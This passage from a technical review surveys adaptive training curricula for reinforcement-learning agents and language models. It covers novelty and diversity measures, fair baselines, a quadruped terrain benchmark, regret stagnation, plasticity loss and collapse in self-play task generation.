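CENIE fits a Gaussian mixture model, which is a sum of bell-shaped curves, to the pairs of states and actions from earlier training. The sum is high where the student has a lot of experience and low where it has little. If the student's rollouts on a new task fall mostly where the sum is low, the task counts as novel. For a racing agent that has driven mainly on straights, a hairpin bend would produce unfamiliar combinations of speed, steering and braking. A straight track with different scenery would add little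 novelty, unless the model's states include the scenery.

Coverage depends on the student as well as the task. A student that gets stuck at the start of an elaborate maze visits only a few familiar squares, so the maze looks less novel than it is. Erratic actions can also lead to unfamiliar states without teaching the student anything useful. Combining CENIE's novelty measure with regret in existing methods improved exploration and performance on unseen tasks in three sets of environments. Regret should help exclude tasks that are new but useless, although it introduces the estimation errors described earlier.

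### Counting new tasks that agents later solve

PATA-EC and CENIE compare individual tasks. To track a whole run, Wang and colleagues proposed ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A new course adds one to the count if it meets two conditions:

- It is neither too easy nor too hard when tested against every agent that the run has produced so far, including archived ones.
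- The system eventually solves it.

The reasoning is that if old agents can already solve every new course, the system has stopped producing meaningful challenges. Impossible courses don't count, because a course must eventually be solved.

In five runs of each system, the original POET's count at first kept pace with Enhanced POET's, but it levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET's count rose almost steadily until the runs ended at 60,000 iterations, slowing slightly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attributed the plateau to the original's few types of obstacle, and the slowdown to harder courses that take longer to train on. The comparison changed both the terrain and the algorithm, so it can't show how much each contributed.

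A flat curve may also reflect the agents' limits. Nasir and colleagues ran Enhanced POET with networks of two sizes, and the smaller network solved significantly fewer courses. With the larger one, the size used in the 2020 experiments, the count rose more slowly after about 13,000 iterations. Their own method, whose networks can grow, had a steadier rise but used more computation, which a chart with iterations on the horizontal axis doesn't show.

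The thresholds also matter. Suppose a run produces five courses under the limits used in the 2019 experiments, where the filter accepts scores from 50 to 300 and a score of 230 counts as a solution.

| Course | Best past agent's score when created | Final score | Counts towards ANNECS? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 310 | 320 | No, too easy |
| 2 | 270 | 300 | Yes |
| 3 | 180 | 235 | Yes |
| 4 | 120 | 225 | No, never solved |
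| 5 | 40 | 60 | No, too hard |

The count is 2. Course 2 qualifies even though an old agent could already solve it, which seems to defeat the measure's purpose. Lowering the upper limit to 230 would exclude it, leaving a count of 1. Lowering the score required for a solution to 220 instead would admit course 4 and raise the count to 3. A little more training on course 4 might have the same effect. Comparisons between systems therefore need the same thresholds and a similar amount of computation. Since the count can never fall, how fast it rises is more informative than its total.

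*General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022) objects that a system that produces only mazes could keep finding variations that its agent struggles with and then solves. This would raise ANNECS without making the agent more capable of anything else. The paper suggests that a general measure might combine the agent's behaviour with some general representation of the tasks.

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a system in which language models write new environments as code, adds a third condition, that a language model must judge the new task interesting compared with the tasks already solved. In three runs, this stricter count kept rising for as long as the researchers had the resources to continue. However, these runs simulated the learning, so they are better evidence that the system can supply varied tasks than that an agent can learn them. The count also depends on how the language model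 judges what is interesting.

### Words, topics and reasoning

With written tasks, a system can change the story while repeating the problem. One question might describe 10 chickens and rabbits with a total of 28 legs, and another 12 motorbikes and cars with a total of 34 wheels. They share few words, but the same pair of equations, with different numbers, solves both. Conversely, "How many prime numbers are below 100?" and "How many square numbers are below 100?" differ by only one word but require different reasoning.

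Researchers therefore measure the diversity of text at several levels. Lexical measures compare words. Self-BLEU, for example, measures how many short runs of words a question shares with the others, so a lower score means more variety. Semantic measures use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that similar meanings lie close together. One of them, the Vendi score, estimates the effective number of different questions in a set:

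Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between all n questions, divided by n. Four identical questions score 1, two pairs of identical questions score 2, and four completely unrelated questions score 4.

Functional measures assess either what a model could learn from the tasks or what reasoning the tasks require. Dineen and colleagues used epiplexity, which estimates how much learnable structure a set of questions contains. The estimate comes from having a model predict the text piece by piece as it learns from it. Endlessly repeated text and random noise both contain little of this structure.

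In their R-Zero runs, the Vendi score and epiplexity stopped changing after the second round, at about the time the questions became too easy. Self-BLEU stayed flat throughout, as did the novelty rate, which is the share of questions whose embedding lies far enough from every question of earlier rounds. The novelty rate uses the same embeddings as the Vendi score, so measuring meaning instead of wording isn't enough by itself to detect the change.

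Li and colleagues call this kind of false variety the "diversity illusion" and describe two forms of it. The local form arises because R-Zero penalises repetition only within a batch. It groups questions with similar wording and penalises each question by its group's share of the batch. In a batch of 100, each of ten near-copies loses 0.1, while a question unlike any other loses 0.01. A proposer that wrote the same 100 distinct questions in every round would therefore receive no larger a penalty than one that always wrote new ones. The surface form arises because the penalty is based on wording, so the questions about rabbits and cars count as different.

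To compare reasoning instead, Li and colleagues had a coding model translate each question into a short Python program, with variables such as x and y in place of the rabbits and cars. They then compared embeddings of the programs. During R-Zero's training, the official repetition penalty fell, while repetition by this measure rose within and between rounds. The program may be wrong, but Li and colleagues argue that it usually keeps the structure of the solution. The method is harder to apply to tasks that don't translate naturally into code.

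As a separate check, GPT-4o compared new questions with the three most similar earlier ones. The share it judged equivalent to an earlier question rose from 71% to 84%. The proposer's range didn't necessarily narrow, because the stock of earlier questions also grew. If a proposer always picks at random from 1,000 kinds of question, the chance that its next question repeats an earlier kind is 39% after 500 questions and 86% after 2,000. Whether or not the range narrowed, the solver sees fewer new problems. The share can also fall as the stock grows, as it did from 59% to 53% when Li and colleagues penalised similarity to past questions.

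High diversity isn't always good, since a set of nonsense questions can be diverse too. Dineen and colleagues found more variety after blocking a random part of the proposer's vocabulary in each batch. To check whether nonsense explained the increase, they used GPT-4.1-mini to pick out the well-posed questions with correct answers, and measured diversity again. For the smaller model, this left 269 questions with blocking and 275 without it. The Vendi score was still 7.1 higher with blocking, compared with 11.4 higher among all well-posed questions, so most of the extra variety on that measure was probably real.

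### Abilities instead of environments

The number of environments is a poor measure of diversity for similar reasons. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied 200 environments in which an agent works from images. They collected 40 rollouts in each, half from a small model and half from a stronger one, and had GPT-5 identify the reusable abilities in them, such as locating a target. After they merged duplicates and removed rare or unstable items, 72 core abilities remained, and 30 of the environments covered all of them.

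Adding more types of environment didn't reliably improve the agents when total computation stayed the same, and sometimes made them worse. This may be partly because tasks can interfere with one another. Models trained on one environment each averaged 48.4, while a single model trained on the mixture averaged 43.2. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the images with text descriptions, the drop was much smaller, from 70.4 to 69.5. Measuring diversity by abilities doesn't show whether one model can learn the tasks together, so Zhu and colleagues also compared the training gradients of different environments and avoided combinations whose gradients pointed in opposing directions.

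## Does adapting the tasks beat simpler training?

Adaptive curricula often beat training on random tasks, but the size of the advantage depends on which random tasks they are compared with. In a 2026 benchmark on simulated four-legged robots, much of the advantage disappeared when the random tasks were easier. The rest appeared mainly on kinds of terrain that the robots had not trained on. For language models, the most carefully controlled test found gains of one or two percentage points.

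### What a fair comparison needs

Every method should get the same budget, but a budget can count policy updates, simulated steps or computing time, and the choice can reverse a result. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested a reward that grades each step of a language model's solution by generating several continuations from it. After the same number of updates, GRPO with this reward was 1.5 percentage points ahead of ordinary GRPO. After the same amount of generated text, it was 14.3 points behind, because the continuations made up 91% of the text. An adaptive curriculum that tests thousands of candidate tasks between updates can also use a lot of computation that a count of updates leaves out.

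The random baseline needs tuning too, as the wall counts in PAIRED's first maze experiments showed. The tests should also include kinds of task that none of the methods used for training.

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can get very different scores. If scores have a standard deviation of 8 points across runs, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 5 points, so a 5-point lead is weak evidence that one method is better.

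Many adaptive methods also begin with easy tasks, and that alone may help, as it did for ACCEL on the walker. To find out what adaptation adds, researchers need a control that trains on easy tasks without responding to the agent's progress.

### Testing on an agent's worst tasks

An agent that always solves 98% of mazes and never solves the other 2% has an excellent average, but it isn't robust. Rutherford and colleagues therefore measured conditional value at risk (CVaR), a term from finance for the average result in the worst cases. They calculated it for each trained agent as follows:

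1. Draw 10,000 random tasks, leaving out impossible ones.
2. Run the agent ten times on each task.
3. Pick the α% of tasks with the lowest solve rates, for example the worst 1%.
4. Run the agent again on those tasks only, and report the solve rate from the new rollouts.

Without the first step's exclusion, impossible tasks would fill the worst group and every method would score zero on them.

The new rollouts in the last step remove a selection bias. Suppose an agent has a true solve rate of 0.5 on every task and gets four rollouts on each. By chance, it will fail all four on about 6% of the tasks and succeed only once on another 25%. The worst quarter will have a measured solve rate of 0.19, although those tasks are no harder than the rest. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) simulated this case with 2,000 tasks. The worst quarter's solve rate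 was 0.19 on the rollouts used to select it and 0.49 on separate rollouts.

Fresh rollouts can't correct errors in which tasks were selected as the worst. The worst group will miss some tasks on which the agent truly does badly but succeeded by luck, so the result tends to be slightly too favourable. CVaR also scores each agent on its own worst tasks, so two agents with the same score may have different weaknesses.

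### Learnability against replay and random tasks

Rutherford and colleagues used CVaR to compare Sampling For Learnability (SFL) with domain randomisation, PLR and ACCEL. With a single robot in JaxNav, all the methods had similar average solve rates over the 10,000 maps, but SFL did better on the worst maps over a wide range of α. The result was similar in plain grid mazes, where most methods did about equally well on the usual hand-designed test mazes and SFL had a significant lead only on the worst-case test.

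SFL's lead was clearer in the other two settings. With four robots sharing a map, SFL beat every other method, and none of the earlier adaptive methods outperformed domain randomisation. In XLand-Minigrid, SFL beat PLR and domain randomisation on both the worst tasks and the ordinary test set. ACCEL was left out there because it couldn't edit the tasks, which came from a fixed database.

Rutherford and colleagues tuned the baselines a fair amount. They first tuned the learning algorithm for domain randomisation, then used the same settings for every method. In JaxNav, they searched for settings specific to each curriculum, using 270 runs for ACCEL, 90 for PLR and 60 for SFL. They trained ten agents per method in the single-robot and maze experiments, and five in the others.

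The experiments matched training budgets in different ways. In the single-robot and XLand-Minigrid experiments, SFL trained for fewer updates to make up for the time it spent scoring tasks. With four robots, all methods got the same number of updates, although SFL took longer than ACCEL. At equal running time, SFL would have had roughly a quarter fewer updates, so its lead there may be somewhat overstated.

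SFL's advantage also depended on the difficulty of the test. In mazes with at most 30 walls instead of 60, all the methods did about equally well. In JaxNav, SFL stayed ahead even on maps with fewer obstacles, probably because steering a robot around a few walls is already difficult.

None of these experiments included a control agent trained only on easy tasks. This matters most in XLand-Minigrid, where SFL chose tasks with fewer rules than average throughout training. An agent trained on random tasks with few rules might have shown part of the same improvement.

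### Fourteen curricula on five robots

Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas included such controls in their benchmark. They trained five simulated quadrupeds: Wrocław University of Science and Technology's W01-TEK, Unitree's Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour and Boston Dynamics' Spot. Eight numbers describe each terrain, including its slope, the height of its stairs and the width of its gaps. Shrinking these features makes the terrain easier, on a scale from 0 (flat) to 1 (full difficulty). A rollout succeeds if the robot covers a set distance without falling. The policy isn't given the terrain's shape, so the robot can sense it only by moving over it.

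Each of the 14 curricula trained five students on each robot, which makes 350 runs. All used PPO, with 300 million simulated steps for W01-TEK and a billion for the others. Three curricula used random terrain without adapting it:

- Uniform randomisation drew terrain at full difficulty.
- The easy-only version shrank the same kind of terrain to a difficulty of 0.1.
- The mixed version gave each terrain a random difficulty between 0 and 1.

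The terrain curriculum comes from common practice in robotics and adapts to the student through hand-designed rules. It keeps 256 random terrains and trains 32 copies of the robot on each. If at least half the copies succeed, that terrain becomes one step harder. If the copies cover less than half the commanded distance on average, the terrain becomes one step easier. The other ten curricula were two forms of replay, four of ACCEL and four of PAIRED.

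The first table gives the percentage of rollouts that succeeded on random terrain at a difficulty of 0.25. The second gives the results on seven families of structured terrain that were absent from every method's training, such as regular stairs, trenches and waves.

| Random terrain | W01-TEK | Go1 | Go2 | Barkour | Spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform randomisation | 84.5 | 34.9 | 20.0 | 20.9 | 14.9 |
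| Easy only | 90.2 | 61.6 | 33.2 | 59.5 | 14.1 |
| Mixed difficulty | 89.9 | 61.2 | 25.9 | 36.4 | 16.2 |
| Terrain curriculum | 87.7 | 62.3 | 34.1 | 60.1 | 16.5 |
| Robust PLR | 86.9 | 45.9 | 23.7 | 33.5 | 14.3 |
| Robust PLR, scored by learnability | 86.3 | 45.1 | 22.0 | 31.1 | 17.0 |
| ACCEL | 90.5 | 53.7 | 27.8 | 54.7 | 17.4 |
| PAIRED | 81.7 | 28.9 | 11.3 | 23.0 | 17.6 |

| Held-out terrain | W01-TEK | Go1 | Go2 | Barkour | Spot |
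|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform randomisation | 52.5 | 30.2 | 20.4 | 22.3 | 9.9 |
| Easy only | 55.4 | 38.6 | 23.8 | 28.3 | 8.0 |
| Mixed difficulty | 58.5 | 42.5 | 27.4 | 34.2 | 11.8 |
| Terrain curriculum | 58.9 | 45.8 | 27.7 | 42.8 | 11.9 |
| Robust PLR | 55.1 | 38.3 | 24.1 | 37.0 | 10.2 |
| Robust PLR, scored by learnability | 55.9 | 40.5 | 24.8 | 45.2 | 15.4 |
| ACCEL | 57.5 | 45.1 | 33.4 | 38.3 | 17.1 |
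| PAIRED | 50.4 | 37.3 | 10.0 | 27.1 | 14.9 |

The researchers also tested every student on random terrain at difficulties of 0.5 and 1. For each of the 20 combinations of robot and test, they grouped the method with the best average with every method not significantly below it. The terrain curriculum was in 13 of these top groups, ACCEL in 11, mixed difficulty in 7, easy-only training in 4 and PAIRED in 1. Uniform randomisation and robust PLR were in none.

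No method did best on every robot and test. On Go1, Go2 and Barkour, the method that did best on random terrain at a difficulty of 0.25 did not do best on held-out terrain. A version of PAIRED in which the two agents copy each other had the best average in all four tests on Spot, but on Go2 it solved only 0.2% of the random terrain.

### What easy tasks explain

On Go1's random terrain, easy tasks account for almost all of the terrain curriculum's improvement over uniform randomisation. The curriculum gained 27.4 points, and easy-only training gained 26.7 without adapting anything. The test may hide some differences between methods, because the robot also has to follow commands to turn, and even perfect steering would cover the required distance in only about 70% of Go1's test tasks. Three methods scored 61–62%, close to that ceiling. But easy-only training and the terrain curriculum were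 also nearly equal on Barkour, at about 60%, where the ceiling is about 95%.

Easy-only training still solved 46.8% of Go1's terrain at a difficulty of 0.5, against 18.8% for uniform randomisation, so it didn't win just because its terrain resembled the test. A more likely explanation is that uniform randomisation spent most of its training on terrain where its students could learn little. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas had set the full range of difficulty to suit the W01-TEK robot. At full difficulty, the best method solved 43.5% of terrain on that robot, 19.1% on Go1 and no more than 5% on the other three. Uniform randomisation was absent from all 20 top groups, but this is therefore evidence against a badly chosen range rather than against random tasks in general.

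Replay partly compensated for the poor terrain range. Robust PLR drew from the same full-difficulty terrain as uniform randomisation but scored 11.0 points higher on Go1 and 12.6 points higher on Barkour, even though it used about a fifth of its steps for scoring instead of learning. It made no significant difference on the other robots. Shrinking the terrain worked better than replay on both Go1 and Barkour and needed no scores or buffer.

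### What adaptation adds

The benefit of adapting is clearer on held-out terrain. On Go1, the terrain curriculum scored 45.8% and easy-only training 38.6%, although the two had tied on random terrain. But mixed difficulty, which doesn't adapt either, scored 42.5%. A fixed mixture can therefore account for 12.3 points of the terrain curriculum's 15.6-point lead over uniform randomisation.

Compared with mixed difficulty, the terrain curriculum gained 3.3 points on Go1's held-out terrain and 8.6 on Barkour's, but less than half a point on the other three robots. ACCEL gained between 2.6 and 6.0 points on four robots and lost one point on W01-TEK. These gains are modest but useful, and the adaptive methods achieved them without anyone choosing the right mixture for each robot. On Barkour, easy-only training was weak on held-out terrain and mixed difficulty was weak on random terrain, so neither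 fixed alternative did well on both tests.

Even the comparison with mixed difficulty doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation, because the terrain curriculum reuses the same 256 terrains throughout training and starts in the lower half of the difficulty range, whereas mixed difficulty keeps drawing new terrain from the whole range. A cleaner control would be to record the sequence of tasks one student got from the curriculum and give it to another student, regardless of how the second was doing. The benchmark also didn't include a fixed mixture limited to part of the range, for example the easier half.

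### How far to trust the rankings

The benchmark covers one learning algorithm and one training budget per robot. On Go1 and Barkour the students were still improving after a billion steps, so longer training might change the methods' ranking. The method labelled SFL in the benchmark is robust PLR with a learnability score. Unlike SFL, it doesn't regularly rebuild its buffer from a large random pool, so its results are little evidence for or against the lead that Rutherford and colleagues found.

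PAIRED's step budget didn't include the antagonist's steps, so its runs simulated twice as many steps as the others and took 1.8–1.9 times as long. Counting those steps would only weaken PAIRED's results, including the Spot results of the version in which both agents copy each other.

The top groups are also less precise than they look. The researchers compared 13 methods with the leader in each of 20 groups, but didn't correct their significance tests for the number of comparisons. About 13 of the 260 comparisons would appear significant at the 5% level even if all the methods were equally good. A method can also get into a top group because its results vary widely. On W01-TEK, the mutual-copying version of PAIRED was in the top group with an average of 70.3% on random terrain and a standard deviation of 26.4 points, while easy-only training, which averaged 90.2% with a standard deviation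 of 0.7 points, was not.

### Controlled tests in language models

Singh and colleagues ran the closest equivalent for language models, committing to their hypotheses and main comparisons in writing beforehand. At each step, their method draws 24 maths problems and predicts the model's chance of solving each one without generating an answer. It trains on the six with predictions closest to 50%, plus two chosen at random. With the same amount of generated text, the method raised accuracy over ordinary GRPO by 1.7 percentage points for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 0.8 for a 1.5-billion-parameter one. With equal training time, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points.

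The experiment used more than 50 runs per method, enough to detect such small differences, and the gains appeared again with new seeds and new problems. Discarding two-thirds of the candidates also moves training through the pool of problems faster, but a control that picked eight of the same 24 at random didn't reproduce the gain. Selection helped mainly where the model was likely to fail more than half of the candidates, a rule that predicted the outcome in five of six tests. But the gains came early in training, and ordinary GRPO with twice the initial learning rate was within half a point of them, so a comparison that hadn't tested a higher learning rate could easily have credited the curriculum with the improvement.

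Larger gains are often measured with a budget that favours the adaptive method. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) introduced LILO, which trains on problems with high learnability, and reports that it outperformed training without it in a third as many steps. But according to *Beyond Normalization* (2026), LILO generates answers to four times as many problems as it trains on, so even with a third of the steps it generates about a third more answers than training without it. LILO may still save time because it makes fewer updates, but the saving is much less than threefold.

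Discarding problems whose answers all receive the same reward also wastes the computation used to generate those answers. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how to avoid this by predicting difficulty before generating any answers. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) compared methods by the number of answers generated and still found a consistent improvement over uniform selection.

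Starting with easy problems seems to matter less for language models than for the robots. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, trained models on arithmetic and logic puzzles in easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed orders, with the same number of updates for each. No order consistently beat uniform sampling. For example, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on arithmetic problems with one to five steps solved 28% of problems with 11 or more steps if it had seen the easy training problems first, and 27% if it had seen the training problems in random order. Uniform sampling already included easy problems, as mixed difficulty did for the robots, and the models could solve some of these before training. The schedules were fixed in advance, so the experiment tested the order of difficulty, not adaptation.

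Zeng and colleagues compared adaptive with fixed difficulty on the same problem generators. They trained four models on 256 types of problem at once. By step 400, the highest difficulty level the adaptive version had reached was 0 on some types and 12 on others. The fixed version drew evenly from levels 0 to 20 on every type and did consistently worse on 50 types of problem that neither version had trained on. This is good evidence that one range doesn't suit every type. But a range up to 20 also gave the model many problems far beyond its ability, much as full-difficulty terrain did for the robots. A lower fixed range would have been a stronger baseline.

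A simple fixed filter can do as well as an adaptive curriculum. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a curriculum that replaces mastered questions with harder ones. Using 13,100 questions per pass, it beat random sampling with 100,000. It only matched two baselines that had permanently removed the easy questions, though it used less computation per pass than they did. A larger version beat all the baselines with similar computation per pass, but it drew on a pool of 461,000 questions, so greater variety may explain part of its lead.

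Zhu and colleagues trained agents that work from images on increasingly large tasks while gradually withdrawing written hints. This worked better than direct training or a curriculum based on task size alone. The hints themselves help a lot. A written description of the state raised the average score on single-turn tasks from 13.5 to 31.7. Separating the hints' effect from that of adaptation would require a control that withdrew the same hints on a fixed schedule.

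Some of the reported gains may be only in training speed. *Prompt replay* (2026) describes a method that reuses problems with solve rates near 50%. Models trained this way improved faster at first, but with aggressive reuse they levelled off earlier and ordinary training eventually caught up. *Actor-Curator* (2026) reports higher scores than uniform sampling on most benchmarks, but it compares the best score each method reached within the first 100 steps. That cutoff favours methods that improve quickly, and picking the best of several noisy scores favours methods whose results fluctuate more.

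The choice of model can also make results misleading. *Prompt replay* warns against relying only on Qwen2.5-Math, which is common in these experiments, because it can improve even when the rewards have little to do with correct answers.

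## Why does improvement stall or collapse?

An agent can stop improving even when the teacher works exactly as intended. In 2024, Beukman and colleagues showed this with two T-shaped mazes. The agent walks up a corridor to a junction and has to turn left in one maze and right in the other, but both mazes look the same to it. The correct turn earns a reward of 1 and the wrong turn earns −1.

If the agent turns left with probability q, its expected return in the maze that needs a left turn is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. A policy built for that maze alone would get a return of 1, so the agent's regret is 2(1 − q). In the other maze its regret is 2q. The larger of the two regrets is smallest when q is 0.5, where both equal 1, so more practice cannot lower it below 1.

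The teacher can also choose ordinary mazes, which give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing. Regret there never exceeds 0.9, so a teacher that maximises regret keeps choosing the T-mazes, even if the agent can't solve a single ordinary maze. This problem is called regret stagnation. Under minimax regret, an agent that fails every ordinary maze is as good as one that solves them all, since both have a largest regret of 1.0. Scoring by learnability wouldn't help here, because an agent that guesses solves each T-maze half the time, and learnability is highest at that success rate.

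### Refining minimax regret

Beukman and colleagues proposed a stricter aim, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret (BLP). It works in stages:

1. Solve the usual minimax regret game. In the example, the teacher chooses the T-mazes and the agent learns to guess at the junction.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise on those tasks. A situation here means everything the agent has observed and done so far in the rollout.
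3. Remove those tasks from the teacher's options and solve the game again, changing only the agent's behaviour in other situations.
4. Repeat until the teacher has chosen every task at some stage.

The agent's regret on the earlier tasks stays the same, because it acts there as before. Its largest regret on the remaining tasks can't rise, because it could always keep its old policy. The final policy is therefore still a minimax regret policy. In the example, regret on the T-mazes stays at 1.0, while regret on the ordinary mazes can fall from 0.9 to 0 if one policy can solve them all. However, the policy may not be the best possible on the later tasks. If an ordinary maze starts out looking like a T-maze, the agent must keep its fixed behaviour until the two look different.

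Their algorithm, ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions), approximates these stages with several replay buffers. It runs robust PLR for a fixed number of steps, then starts a new buffer that excludes tasks the agent couldn't tell apart from those in earlier buffers. The same network acts in every stage, but in later stages it learns only from the parts of a rollout that could not have come from an earlier task.

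One test was a game with 64 levers, where the correct lever gives a reward of 1 and any other gives −1. The teacher can reveal or hide the correct lever, and hiding it multiplies the rewards by ten. Guessing when the answer is hidden has a regret of about 19.7, while the largest possible regret when it is visible is 2, so robust PLR trained almost entirely on games with hidden answers. In those games, agents trained with robust PLR and ReMiDi both found the correct lever about once in 64 attempts, the best possible rate. ReMiDi's agents also chose correctly every time the answer was visible, but robust PLR's agents failed because they had rarely trained with visible answers.

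Simulated robots showed the same problem when the teacher could choose between a walking task and a task that required guessing a hidden action. On walking without disturbances, the ant robot's mean return was 257 with ReMiDi and −50 with robust PLR. In a maze experiment where the teacher could blindfold the agent, the robust PLR teacher did so almost every time. Agents trained this way did worse than those trained with ReMiDi, though they still solved many of the test mazes.

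ReMiDi must determine whether a sequence of observations could have come from an earlier task. Beukman and colleagues could compute this exactly in their test environments, but it may be impractical elsewhere. In theory, ReMiDi may also need as many stages as there are tasks, but they ran only a small number, such as four, and assumed that each had converged. They designed the environments to contain regret that training can't remove. Such regret had not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks, partly because a teacher with inaccurate regret estimates is less likely to stay fixed on the tasks that have it. They expect it to matter more as estimates improve and environments become more complex.

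### Students that lose the ability to learn

The student's own network can also cause a stall. A changing curriculum keeps changing the mix of situations in which the value function must predict returns, and the policy learns from those predictions. The student's results determine which tasks come next, so a network that is learning poorly may also get less useful tasks.

In 2026, Obando-Ceron and colleagues studied this by training agents with PPO and PLR in three versions of Kinetix, for 2 billion steps and with five runs per setting. Small tasks have up to 7 shapes and 1 joint, Medium tasks up to 9 and 2, and Large tasks up to 16 and 6. The network's weights grew in all three versions, but most in Large. There, the value function also got worse at ranking situations by the return that followed, and the network's internal representations of different situations became more alike. Performance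 was also worst in Large.

These signs might cause poor learning or only accompany it, so the researchers tried to counteract them directly. Weight clipping limits the size of every weight in the value network after each update. HL-Gauss has the network predict probabilities for 51 ranges of return instead of a single number, which limits the effect of very large prediction errors. Together, the two methods raised solve rates and returns under PLR, SFL and ACCEL, without changing the curriculum rules or the number of steps. In the Large tasks, weight clipping alone did about as well as both together.

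The difference widened with longer training. On Small tasks, the ordinary PLR agent's return declined between 2 billion and 5 billion steps, while the stabilised agent's return kept rising. A comparison of curricula that ends at a plateau may therefore measure the limits of the student's network.

Another experiment tested forgetting by training agents on Small tasks, then Medium, then Small again, with the same replay buffer throughout. After the return to Small, the ordinary agent lost much of what it had gained on human-designed Medium tasks, but the stabilised agent kept more. Because the researchers tested only Medium tasks, they couldn't tell whether the ordinary agent had overwritten old skills or become less able to learn in general.

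Stabilising the network also helped agents trained with domain randomisation, whose task distribution never changes, so an adaptive curriculum is not the only source of the damage. The experiments don't show how much damage the curriculum adds. They also don't prove that growing weights cause the stall, since weight clipping may help in other ways.

Plateaus can also come from noisy updates. PPO collects rollouts from many parallel copies of an environment, then takes several training steps on that fixed batch. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) found that late in training, a batch can become a poor guide to whether an update improves the policy. Smaller steps or larger batches address this. With more than a million parallel environments, performance kept improving for up to a trillion steps. In Obando-Ceron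 and colleagues' experiments on Small tasks, the benefit of adding environments levelled off at about 2,000 when total experience stayed the same. Stabilising the network helped both at that number and with only 128 environments, so it seems to address a partly separate problem.

Performance can collapse even when the set of tasks is fixed. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on competitive programming with REINFORCE and a reward of 1 or 0. In one long run, accuracy rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps and fell almost to zero by step 200. Shorter runs with several seeds and two model sizes showed the same rise and fall. Lin attributes the collapse to excessive optimisation, which narrows the model's behaviour around patterns that happened to earn reward early. GRPO gave better final results than REINFORCE, but accuracy still ended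 each 20-step stretch about 17 points below its peak. A collapse during self-play is therefore weak evidence that the task proposer caused it, unless a run on fixed tasks avoids the collapse.

### What a validity gate prevents

When a language model writes its own tasks, bad tasks can also enter training. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and predict their outputs. A validity gate admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. They varied the gate and the rewards separately to find out which matters more for stability.

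The solver gave 16 answers per program. It was rewarded either for matching the interpreter's output or for agreement, the share of the 16 answers that were the same. The proposer earned 1 minus the solve rate, measured against either the interpreter's output or the output the proposer had stated. The researchers repeated the experiment in a small language that has 15 operators and whose programs always return a single integer.

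| Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Gate | Python accuracy | Small-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| Interpreter's output | Interpreter's output | On | 71% | 61% |
| Interpreter's output | Agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
| Its own stated output | Agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| Interpreter's output | Interpreter's output | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
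| Its own stated output | Interpreter's output | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Interpreter's output | Agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Its own stated output | Agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, every run with the gate improved and every run without it collapsed, whatever the rewards. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on details like Python's random ordering of some collections or the way it displays decimals. This made the interpreter's output partly arbitrary, so even a solver rewarded for matching it could learn little from it.

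In the small language, which can't produce ambiguous outputs, solvers rewarded for matching the interpreter stayed near their starting accuracy without the gate, while those rewarded for agreement collapsed. The gains with the gate are less certain than the collapses, because each test had only 150 problems, which gives each figure a standard error of about 4 points.

Rewarding agreement fails differently, by reinforcing a wrong answer when it is the most common one. Suppose 8 of the 16 answers are the same wrong answer, 5 are correct, and the other 3 all differ. The common wrong answer earns 0.5 and the correct one 0.31, which is below the group's average of 0.36, so GRPO makes the correct answer less likely. Once all 16 answers agree on the wrong one, each earns 1 and the gradient disappears, so the solver stays wrong. In Python without the gate, the solver reached this state within about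 200 steps. With the gate, agreement and accuracy stayed close together, probably because sound reasoning about a clear program leads to one answer, whereas a program that doesn't run has no correct answer for the solver to converge on.

### How a better-informed proposer can hasten collapse

When the solver's reward was agreement and the gate was off, Python training collapsed faster if the proposer's reward used the interpreter's output. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. Their explanation, combined with the reward formulas, runs as follows:

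1. The proposer earns more when the solver's answer differs from the real output. This steers it towards clean programs that have a definite output.
2. The solver's reward ignores the real output. On clean, well-structured programs its answers converge easily, so one answer soon has a majority.
3. Each update strengthens the majority answer, whether it is right or wrong, until all 16 answers agree.
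4. If the shared answer is wrong, the solve rate is 0 and the proposer earns the maximum reward of 1. Neither reward now favours a change. (Absolute Zero avoids this last step by giving the proposer nothing for a task that the solver never solves.)

The experiments showed the difference in speed but did not test this explanation separately. Pu and colleagues also argue that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the second step. In the small language, the run with the better-informed proposer ended at 38%, compared with 18% for the other run. The paradox is therefore a reason to check the solver's reward as well as the proposer's, rather than a general argument against giving the proposer access to the truth.

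### Partial leaks and an empty pool

A real gate may let some invalid tasks through. Pu and colleagues simulated this by admitting each failed program with a fixed probability, using agreement as the solver's reward:

| Chance of admitting a failed program | Accuracy on output prediction |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.4% |
| 5% | 66.8% |
| 20% | 65.1% |
| 40% | 0.4% |

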